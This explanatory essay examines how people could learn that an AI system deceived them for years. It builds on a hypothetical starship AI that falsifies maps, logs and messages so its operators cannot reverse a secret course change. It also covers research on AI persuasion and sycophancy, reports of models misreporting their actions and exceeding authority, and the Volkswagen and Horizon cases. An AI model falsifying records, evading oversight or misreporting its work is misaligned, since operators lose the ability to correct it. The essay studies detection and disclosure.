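# Convincing a population that an AI system has deceived it for years

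## What is the problem of convincing people that a machine deceived them?

The problem of convincing people that a machine deceived them arises when a group has relied for years on an AI system that gave it a false picture of the world, and someone who has discovered this has to convince the others. This is harder than ordinary correction because nearly everything the group knows, including most of what it could use to check the claim, came through the same system. Nobody has documented a full-scale case, but researchers have studied parts of the problem, such as how chatbots shift people's opinions, how participants in a deceptive experiment react when the experimenter tells them the truth, and how censored populations respond to outside news.

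### The ship case

Suppose an AI system steers a spacecraft carrying forty operators and two thousand passengers on a voyage of several decades. The system also reads the sensors, keeps the log, draws the map that hangs in the dining hall, and relays every message to and from home. Nine years ago it turned the ship toward a different destination, but everyone aboard believes the ship is still on course and will arrive in eleven years. Since the turn, the system has kept drawing the old course on the map, written log entries to match, and altered any message that would have revealed the change. The operators would have reversed the turn if they had known about it, so the false map keeps the ship on its new course.

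The operators supervise the system and can inspect parts of it. They can open equipment bays, compare the fuel in a tank with the figure in the log, restart a subsystem or ask the AI test questions. The passengers can't do any of this and depend on the map, the announcements and whatever the operators tell them.

The operators' advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because most of their gauge readings pass through the system's own software. Tests are informative only if the system behaves the same way during them as it does the rest of the time. That is already doubtful for existing AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. Both groups lack an independent channel, meaning a source of information that the deceiver can neither alter nor select. A hand-held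 telescope at a real window would be one, but not a telescope whose image the AI system renders on a screen.

An operator who discovers the turn has to convince both fellow operators and passengers. Fellow operators can repeat some of the measurements. To the passengers, the claim that the AI deceived them is another message, from a source with a shorter track record than the map's.

### What counts as deception

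Deception here means systematically causing false beliefs in others because those beliefs serve the deceiver's goal. This definition closely follows the one in *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues, in which causing the false beliefs must serve some end other than finding out what is true. The survey's examples range from strategic game play to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right.

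An error can leave people just as lost as deception can. If a star tracker had drifted nine years ago and the system had steered by the wrong position ever since, the map and everyone's beliefs would be false, but the system would be navigating by the same position it displayed. In the ship case, the system navigates by one position and displays another. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) builds this difference into a definition that requires no access to a machine's inner workings. Under that definition, an algorithm is deceptive if its operation causes someone to accept a false proposition, meaning to act as though it were true, while the algorithm itself does not operate as though it were true. An investigator could therefore look for evidence such as thruster firings that make sense only for a course other than the one on the map.

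A system can also deceive people without making false statements. The same paper counts strategic omission and technically true but misleading outputs as deception, and *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites philosophers who include maintaining a false belief as well as causing one. A nine-year deception would probably consist mostly of maintaining a false belief. The system needs to provide one false map at the start, and can then answer many questions about engines and oxygen accurately while leaving out the turn.

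Honest persuasion, like deception, changes beliefs on purpose, but the honest persuader is trying to bring people to what the evidence supports and loses nothing if they check. Whoever exposes the deception will also have to persuade people, and the two sides may look much alike to a passenger. Each offers charts and a confident explanation, and each warns against the other.

Some readers will object that deception requires an intention, and that nobody knows whether machines have intentions. Park and colleagues answer that their definition does not strictly require a system to have the goal of producing false beliefs; it focuses on whether the system produces them systematically. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also sets intentions aside and asks whether a system's signals lead the receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. *Difficulties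 with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a middle position. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it lets us predict its behaviour. The paper adds that this test can be much harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and because models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

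*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) grants that deceptive behaviour does harm whatever lies behind it, as old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers. But it points out that a behavioural definition doesn't settle whether the model selected the misleading behaviour for its expected effect or a human built the deceptive objective in. On the ship, some long-dead programmer might have written a rule that the map always shows the planned course, and the passengers would be no better off. Yet a fixed rule does nothing when an operator pins up a corrected map, whereas a system that selects its outputs for their effect on people's beliefs may respond. The operator can leave the machine's intentions out of the accusation, since "it displayed one course and steered another" is easier to prove than any claim about its intentions, but still has to plan the disclosure for a system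 that may react.

### Four steps that can each fail

Four things must happen before the people on the ship stop living by the false map. At least one person must obtain good evidence of the deception (discovery) and tell the others (disclosure). The others must believe it (acceptance) and then revise the other beliefs they built on the false one (repair). The idea of a population living with a false picture of the world made by a machine comes from both AI safety writing and science fiction, and in the best-known stories the process fails at different steps.

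In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how people might fail to discover that AI systems were deceiving them. In the story, machine-learning systems come to run factories, investment and defence. People can no longer follow the details, so they judge the systems by results. They uncover some early frauds. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt its outgoing communications to make all look well from outside. People respond sensibly by penalising a system whenever a fraud surfaces later, auditing the auditors, and backing up each camera with a hundred others.

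These repairs work for a long time, but they also push every system toward the same target of having no trouble reported. Meanwhile, machines take over building the sensors, communication lines and audits, so anyone who wants to investigate a suspicion has to use another machine. Some auditing systems always find nothing wrong. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always find a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way a person would understand. People grow numb to the warnings. Finally, the machinery for detecting problems breaks down "in a way that leaves no trace on any of our reports", and the machines stop or kill those who would intervene.

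Christiano did not offer this story as his forecast. He wrote that, compared with what he expects, alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) is somewhat harder in the story, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He guessed that the story falls around the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also noted that a system with some other goal would only have to make sure that people could not fix the problem, and could leave the sensors alone. For most of the story the reports are roughly true, while people grow more dependent on AI over the years. The picture becomes wholly false only at the end, when nobody is in a position to disclose anything. The ship case is milder because it supposes that people live through the deception and that one of them finds a way to check.

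In J. G. Ballard's "Thirteen to Centaurus", which *Amazing Stories* printed in April 1962, the deceivers are human and the breakdown comes at disclosure. Thirteen people from three families live in a windowless Station that most of them take for the whole world. Their doctor, Francis, lets a teenager named Abel into a secret: the Station is a starship bound for Alpha Centauri, and the others must not know or they would never be happy. That is false as well. The Station is a dome in a hangar on Earth, fifty years into an experiment on whether people could endure such a voyage. (The reviewer at Science Fiction Ruminations (2019) knows of no earlier story about a faked generation ship.)

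According to Christopher Phoenix's essay for the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams, when Francis's superiors want to close the project, Francis insists that the crew could not survive losing the world they believe in. He says the only humane option is to stop the births and let the living generation die out inside. The superiors agree. One of them, Colonel Chalmers, has already told Francis that the project degrades human dignity, in a speech that the review site SFF Remembrance reproduces, but he has no quick way to end it either. Francis then seals himself in with the crew and finds a hole in the outer dome through which the previous captain had watched supplies come in. The captain knew of the deception, chose to stay, and told only Abel before he died. Abel kept quiet because the others' ignorance let him rule them.

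Nobody in the story tests Francis's argument by telling the whole crew. Two people inside did learn the truth and carried on, which is some evidence against his argument, although both had their own reasons to stay. Phoenix rejects the premise and thinks people could live happily on such a ship while knowing they would never see its destination. An operator on the ship in the running example should still expect to hear Francis's argument, both from kind colleagues and from colleagues with something to lose.

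In Philip K. Dick's story "I Hope I Shall Arrive Soon", which *Playboy* published in December 1980 as "Frozen Journey", a ship's AI deceives a passenger, Victor Kemmings. A fault in his cryonic suspension leaves him conscious with ten years of the voyage to go. To keep him sane, the system feeds him scenes from his own memory, but old guilt and anxiety spoil them. He wishes only for the trip to end, so the system repeatedly simulates the arrival, and he sees through it each time. When the ship really lands, his first wife, Martine, is waiting for him on the colony planet, and he takes her for another simulation. Summaries at The World Dick Made and Philip K. Dick Fans both describe this ending, and according to the second, he has been through it too many times to believe it.

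Unlike the ship's passengers, who trust the map too much, Kemmings trusts too little. His case shows that people who learn a source has deceived them may stop believing anything that reaches them through the same channel, even a true correction.

Repair can fail even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the passengers accept that the ship turned nine years ago. They have spent those nine years rationing food for the old arrival date, training their children for the old destination and deciding which of their neighbours were cranks. A passenger can sincerely say the map is false and still follow a ration plan that runs out in eleven years. The AI system also supplied the medical records and the letters from home, and admitting that the map was false does not settle which of those were genuine.

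### How far evidence should move a belief

Whether the passengers are unreasonable to refuse to believe the operator depends on how much the operator's evidence should raise their confidence in its claim. The standard answer in probability theory is Bayes' rule, which uses two quantities. The prior is how probable a person considers a claim before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds the person should hold afterwards. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 99 and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten should end at 10 to 99, or a probability of about nine percent.

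A passenger in that position has revised their belief correctly in light of the evidence and still thinks the operator is probably wrong. After nine uneventful years, it is understandable to begin with strong doubt, and one piece of decent evidence should not be enough to overcome it.

The ratio depends on how likely a finding is if the ship secretly turned and how likely it is if the ship did not, and people easily forget the second. Suppose the operator finds less fuel in a tank than the log records. A secret turn would explain the gap, but so would a leak or a bad gauge, so the finding should change people's minds only a little. Seeing a star in the wrong place through a real window should change their minds a great deal, because it is close to certain if the ship turned and very hard to explain if it did not.

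Evidence that is equally probable whether or not a claim is true has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change anyone's belief, however vivid it is. Christiano's sceptical auditors, for example, report a problem whether or not one exists, so people have no reason to update on their reports, and the numbness in his story is partly a correct response to useless alarms. Kemmings has the same trouble on the colony planet. The ship has already shown him convincing simulations of arrival, so he would be about as likely to see Martine in another simulation as in reality, and looking at her longer does not help him tell which he is in.

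## How far have AI systems misled people so far?

No AI system is known to have deliberately deceived a population for years. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a successful deception would leave no public record. A better reason to doubt it is that the technology is young. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so no chatbot of its kind has been in use for even half as long as the ship's nine-year deception.

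Several parts of the ship case have occurred separately, though. Models have given testers false reports of their own actions. AI systems have changed people's opinions more effectively than expert human persuaders. Some users have spent months building false beliefs with a chatbot's encouragement. A research team used AI accounts to deceive an online community, whose members learned of it only afterwards.

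### False reports to operators

The ship's operators rely on the AI system's own log to know what it has done. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned model partly because its accounts of its own work were unreliable. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model, due out in October, showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or on telling users what it had done.

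Little of the evidence behind this decision is public. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not name them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the model misreported its actions, how much the false reports mattered, or whether every case was deception in the sense used here. A model that leaves an action out of its summary may have lost track of it. The evidence of deception would be stronger if a model reported one thing but kept working as though another were true.

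The UK government's AI Security Institute saw behaviour closer to that in GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6.1 Astra builds. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the institute gave the model simulated cybersecurity tasks before its public release. It completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts. All of this took place in simulation, with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off, and the institute noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour. A model might behave worse if it thinks the victims are imaginary, or better if it thinks it is being tested.

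Testers can catch a false report only if they have some other record of the model's actions, and the ship's operators mostly have none.

OpenAI intends to find the root cause and train later models with rewards for the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Whether that helps depends on how well the people or programs giving the rewards can tell an accurate report from one that only looks accurate. In Christiano's story, people also penalised every fraud they found, and this worked for a long time.

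### Persuasion in a single conversation

The ship's AI system doesn't need to argue for the map while everyone believes it. If an operator contradicted the system, it would have to argue, and the passengers would hear from two competing persuaders. Earlier experiments had shown that a chatbot can lead people to adopt or give up conspiracy beliefs, but not how it compares with a skilled human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments in which persuaders had 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

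In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted participants' ratings relative to the control group, and how much further the AI shifted them.

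| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
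| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

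Most of the AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims. These percentages are based on correlations, and the limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the number of claims as the cause.

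Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). A passenger's own sense of who is being honest would therefore be a poor guide. An operator who argues with the system by text message would also make fewer claims than the system, however strong the operator's case.

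The fourth experiment measured what people did as well as what they said. Claude Opus 4.6 and human canvassers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. People may be harder to persuade when more than a pound is at stake.

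The effects faded. When the team asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments about the same issues five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. One fourteen-minute conversation can't keep two thousand people believing something for nine years, but the ship's system shows them the map every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain such effects or add to them. They also caution that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. This may help the operator, who has eaten in the same dining hall as the passengers for years.

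### Months with one chatbot

Some people have already had something like repeated exposure, and the results can be severe. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from using a chatbot. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user becomes increasingly certain of a false belief. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

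The Stanford-led team drew up 28 categories of message and used an AI model to check every message for them. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 percent of the users' messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent. Moore and colleagues put the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy at more than 70 percent in one place and more than 80 percent in another. Nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel. The chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against these theories.

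These percentages are approximate, since the AI model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9 percent of the time in a test sample. The logs also don't measure how common such spirals are, because the team sought out people who reported harm and left out logs without evidence of delusions. They don't measure how much each chatbot contributed to a user's beliefs either, because a user who is already losing touch with reality may also write more messages.

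Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Most of the team works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or the University of Toronto. They used AI models to look for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality. In 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, they found the severe form, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. In 0.048 percent, or about one in 2,100, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The team calculates that, at the first rate, a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day.

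Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots more often distorted reality by endorsing what a user already believed than by inventing something new. This makes the cases hard to classify as deception. Park and colleagues count sycophancy as deception, but a chatbot that encourages a user's delusion gains nothing obvious from the user's belief in a theory of faster-than-light travel. It might benefit indirectly, through training. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Because developers use human approval in training, they may reward a chatbot for agreeing with false beliefs without intending to.

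Both rates probably miss some cases. The team could examine only single transcripts, so a belief that grew slowly over fifty conversations might look harmless in each one. A user who never learns that a belief is false may also leave no sign of it. The ship's transcripts would look even less suspicious, with passengers asking when they will arrive and the system politely giving the same answer each time. An investigator with no other source for the ship's position would have no reason to flag any of it.

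### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum. Members of the forum post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. A member who finds a reply convincing awards its author a "delta". The forum has more than 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

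After the experiment came to light, the moderators released the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) counted 1,532 of them, posted by 33 accounts in 1,515 discussions. Press reports based on the experimenters' draft paper put the number above 1,700. The AI models wrote some comments for a general reader. For others, a model first guessed a member's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so that the reply could be tailored to them. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each discussion, the system produced sixteen candidate replies, and another AI model chose the one to post.

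Many of the comments contained lies about who was writing. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9 percent of the comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity in the first person. The models wrote these lies, but the researchers behind the accounts had set the goal of changing minds and decided to conceal the AI. The deception was therefore by people using AI, not by an AI system pursuing its own ends.

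It's unclear how persuasive the AI comments were. In an unpublished draft, the researchers claimed they were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. But the study didn't control for other bots, trolls, deleted posts or the way the forum's delta system works, according to a critique in Pursuit, *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*. Members also award deltas publicly, and can give one for a good argument without changing their minds for long. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are much better evidence of AI's persuasive ability.

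The researchers first told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication, then told the forum's members on 26 April. Their post listed the accounts involved, described some of the false identities and included a statement from the researchers, much of which appears in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said the importance of the topic justified it. They also said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

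The moderators did not accept this. In a complaint quoted by Search Engine Journal, they said the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. One moderator told Retraction Watch that manipulating the forum's members was "a line we cannot accept being crossed", and that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first.

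The university at first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the findings too valuable to suppress. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Within days, as criticism grew, the university changed its position and told the news site that the results would not be published. The researchers then apologised again, this time for the discomfort they had caused, and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

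Members were angry, and many of the roughly 1,500 comments under the moderators' post were about trust. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. One Retraction Watch reader thought the experiment had only broken a trust that was misplaced to begin with. Another replied that if such accounts became common, they would stop letting anything they read online change their mind. That is only one anonymous reader, but the reaction resembles that of Kemmings, who couldn't believe he had really arrived after so many false arrivals.

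The reports describe plenty of outrage and hardly any denial, so members seem to have accepted the news with little resistance. It helped that the deceivers had confessed, that the message came from moderators the members already knew, and that anyone could check the list of accounts. Reddit and the university also treated the experiment as real. The AI accounts had already stopped, so none of them argued back. Members also had little to lose by believing the news, perhaps only the embarrassment of having conceded a point to a machine. An operator on the ship would have almost none of these advantages.

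The experiment leaves more doubt about the other steps. The members learned of it because the researchers told them, so it offers no evidence that they would have discovered it themselves. The published accounts also do not establish whether people persuaded by an invented trauma counsellor later returned to their earlier views.

### What separates these cases from the ship

The longest of these deceptions lasted months. Nobody has observed an AI system maintaining a false picture for nine years, and the extra time might hurt the system as well as help it. People would build more of their lives on the false belief and have more to lose by giving it up. But the system would also have to keep nine years of logs, maps and letters consistent, and each new entry could introduce a mistake that someone could find.

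None of the AI systems controlled everything that people could learn, either. A member of r/changemyview could look up a statistic from a suspicious comment. A chatbot user could close the application and ask a sister or a doctor, and some of the people in Moore and colleagues' sample found a support group. Participants whom an AI had persuaded went home to their usual newspapers and friends, which may partly explain why the effect faded. The ship's passengers have no such outside contact to weaken their false belief.

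The false beliefs in these cases were also scattered. The Zurich accounts argued about hundreds of subjects with different people, and a person in a delusional spiral usually holds a belief that nobody around them shares, so family and friends may notice something is wrong. Everyone aboard the ship, by contrast, holds the same false belief. A passenger who doubted the map and asked around would hear the same arrival date from two thousand people, all of whom had got it from the map.

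## How could a long deception be discovered?

To expose a long deception, someone has to obtain a fact that the AI system did not supply, or notice that two things it said can't both be true. Engineers exposed cheating software in cars by testing the cars on the road with their own instruments. British postmasters exposed a faulty accounting system after many of them had spent years believing they were the only one with a problem. More recently, investigators have used the records AI agents left behind to reconstruct what happened, and researchers have tried to find out what a model knows by examining the model itself.

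### Measuring with other instruments

From the 2009 model year until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States whose software could recognise an emissions test. In a laboratory test, the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. According to a notice of violation issued by the US Environmental Protection Agency on 18 September 2015, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched a test, the car ran its full pollution controls. On the road it ran weaker ones and gave off far more nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs. The laboratories' readings were correct, but they did not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

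The people who exposed this weren't looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. American limits were stricter, so it wanted to test diesels sold there and show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. This account comes from the project timeline by CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University that did the testing. The ICCT asked for proposals in November 2012, and the centre tested three cars between March and May 2013.

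Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) used a portable measurement system, a set of gas analysers carried in the car to sample its exhaust as it drives. They drove the cars on routes typical of Californian cities and countryside. They also drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* The university's summary in WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxide, and the other 5 to 20 times the limit.

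Two comparisons made these numbers hard to dismiss. The third car, from another manufacturer, stayed within the limit on most routes, so the analysers and the Californian hills probably didn't cause the high readings. Both Volkswagens also met the limit when tested on rollers at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, so their pollution controls could evidently work.

Still, the tests revealed a discrepancy but not its cause. After the team delivered its report on 15 May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall. The Californian regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. On 3 September 2015, almost sixteen months after the report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the regulator that they had used a "defeat device". They did so only after American regulators made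 clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

An operator on the ship could do something similar with a sextant, a real window and a printed star catalogue. If the ship travels at a tenth of the speed of light, the stars appear to crowd toward the direction of travel, and a turn of thirty degrees would change the angle between some pairs of stars by about three degrees, or six times the width of the full Moon as seen from Earth. A hand-held sextant can measure angles to a small fraction of a degree. To know what the angles should be, the operator needs a catalogue and a flight plan printed before departure, because a copy on a screen would come through the system.

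As with the cars, the result would show that the map is wrong but not why. To tell deception from a faulty star tracker, the operator would need more evidence, such as a record of the thruster firings.

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests by checking a fixed list of conditions, so it didn't recognise a test carried out on a public road with gas analysers in the car. An AI system that reads the ship's messages might recognise the plan before anyone reached the window. It could then close the shutters, supposedly for maintenance, or announce that the glass distorts starlight. The operator would do well to take the measurement before discussing it.

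### Comparing notes

Around September 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu and a predecessor company. Postmasters, who ran branches under contract, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much money the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office usually made the postmaster pay the difference.

Bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software sometimes produced shortfalls that weren't real. The Post Office demanded the money anyway, and between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted postmasters and their staff in England and Wales based on Horizon's figures. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, concluded in the first volume of its report that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that many thousands more had been wrongly blamed for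 losses that never happened.

Horizon was faulty, not deceptive. It had no goal that a false shortfall could serve, and it didn't keep a separate set of accounts hidden from the postmasters. People concealed its faults. Williams found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that the system could produce false losses, and that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew this or should have known it. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for practically the whole life of the first version, which ran until 2010.

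#### Why each postmaster felt alone

Postmasters whose books didn't balance rang a helpdesk, and many later complained that it had made them feel that nobody else had the problem. One was Martin Griffiths, who ran a branch in Ellesmere Port. His shortfalls began in about 2009. The inquiry's *Case Illustrations* describe how his sister told him that others were reporting the same thing and had formed a group. By then he was too depressed to respond. He took his own life in 2013, after his family had paid the Post Office large sums, including his parents' savings of about £62,000.

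Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a village branch, made 256 calls to the helpdesk about transactions and balancing before the audit that ended her career in 2008. The Post Office could therefore have seen that something was going wrong across many branches, while each postmaster saw only one. Isolated postmasters also had other possible explanations, such as theft by an assistant or a wrong key they had pressed themselves.

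The postmasters could count the money in the cash drawer themselves, and those who knew they hadn't taken any had evidence that Horizon was wrong. But they couldn't prove their innocence to anyone else this way, because a thief would also have denied taking money.

#### How they found one another

Alan Bates, who lost his branch in north Wales after disputing Horizon's figures, began campaigning in 2003. In May 2009 a computing magazine printed similar accounts from seven postmasters, and others who read them recognised their own experience. That November, Bates and others founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. Members of Parliament also helped, because postmasters from different places had brought them the same complaint. By 2016 the group was ready to sue, with about 555 claimants.

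Comparing cases strengthened the evidence that the software was at fault. One unexplained shortfall suggests that somebody took the money, but theft is a much less likely explanation when hundreds of people who have never met make the same complaint and their branches share little except the software. Theft was still possible, and the Post Office could point to the thousands of branches that used Horizon and balanced their books, so somebody had to examine the system itself to settle the matter.

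Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, in 2012. In its interim report of July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no system-wide problem with the software, but it described two defects that had affected 76 branches and criticised how the Post Office investigated shortfalls. The Post Office ended the firm's engagement in 2015.

The court case finally opened Fujitsu's records, including a log of known errors that support staff had kept for years. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), given on 16 December, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times and that the first version of Horizon was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts from a distance without the postmaster's knowledge, something the Post Office had long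 denied.

Computer Weekly reported that two insiders helped him reach these findings: Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee turned whistleblower, and Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect on the Post Office account. The Post Office had called Godeseth as its own witness, but his evidence damaged its case so badly that its lawyers attacked his accuracy.

#### Why courts believed the computer

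Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement as too burdensome. It accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or result from someone entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed the section, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

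It is sensible to presume that a parking meter is working correctly. But Horizon's errors were neither obvious nor caused by bad typing, and Fujitsu held the records that contained evidence of them. A postmaster needed the error log to challenge the presumption, but couldn't get it without already having grounds to suspect an error.

Some Post Office prosecutions looked odd. In April 2007 auditors told Harjinder Butoy, who ran a Post Office branch in Nottinghamshire, that everything was fine. By his account, other auditors came a week later and found a shortfall, which the Post Office eventually put at more than £200,000. A jury convicted him on ten counts, and he spent about 14 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions in 2021. In January 2025 the UK government asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

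#### Why the Post Office resisted

Postmasters started to complain almost as soon as the Post Office introduced Horizon, but it took them two decades to win the argument. Every branch ran on the system, so admitting to serious errors would have cast doubt on all of the Post Office's accounts. Each conviction of a postmaster then made the errors harder to admit. In 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss a bug that had affected about 60 branches. The notes of the meeting, which the High Court later saw, included a warning that news of the bug could affect ongoing court cases.

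The Post Office was also the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in many of these cases, so it often didn't have to convince any outsider before a case reached court. In July 2013 a barrister working on its prosecutions advised that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office soon stopped prosecuting on Horizon evidence, but the convicted postmasters' lawyers didn't see that advice until 2020.

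Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat", according to the Law Gazette. The barrister Paul Marshall, in his essay *Denialism* (2020), treated the case as an example of denial by an institution. Self-interest would also explain much of the denial, and the two explanations are compatible, since managers with a lot to lose may sincerely avoid finding out the truth.

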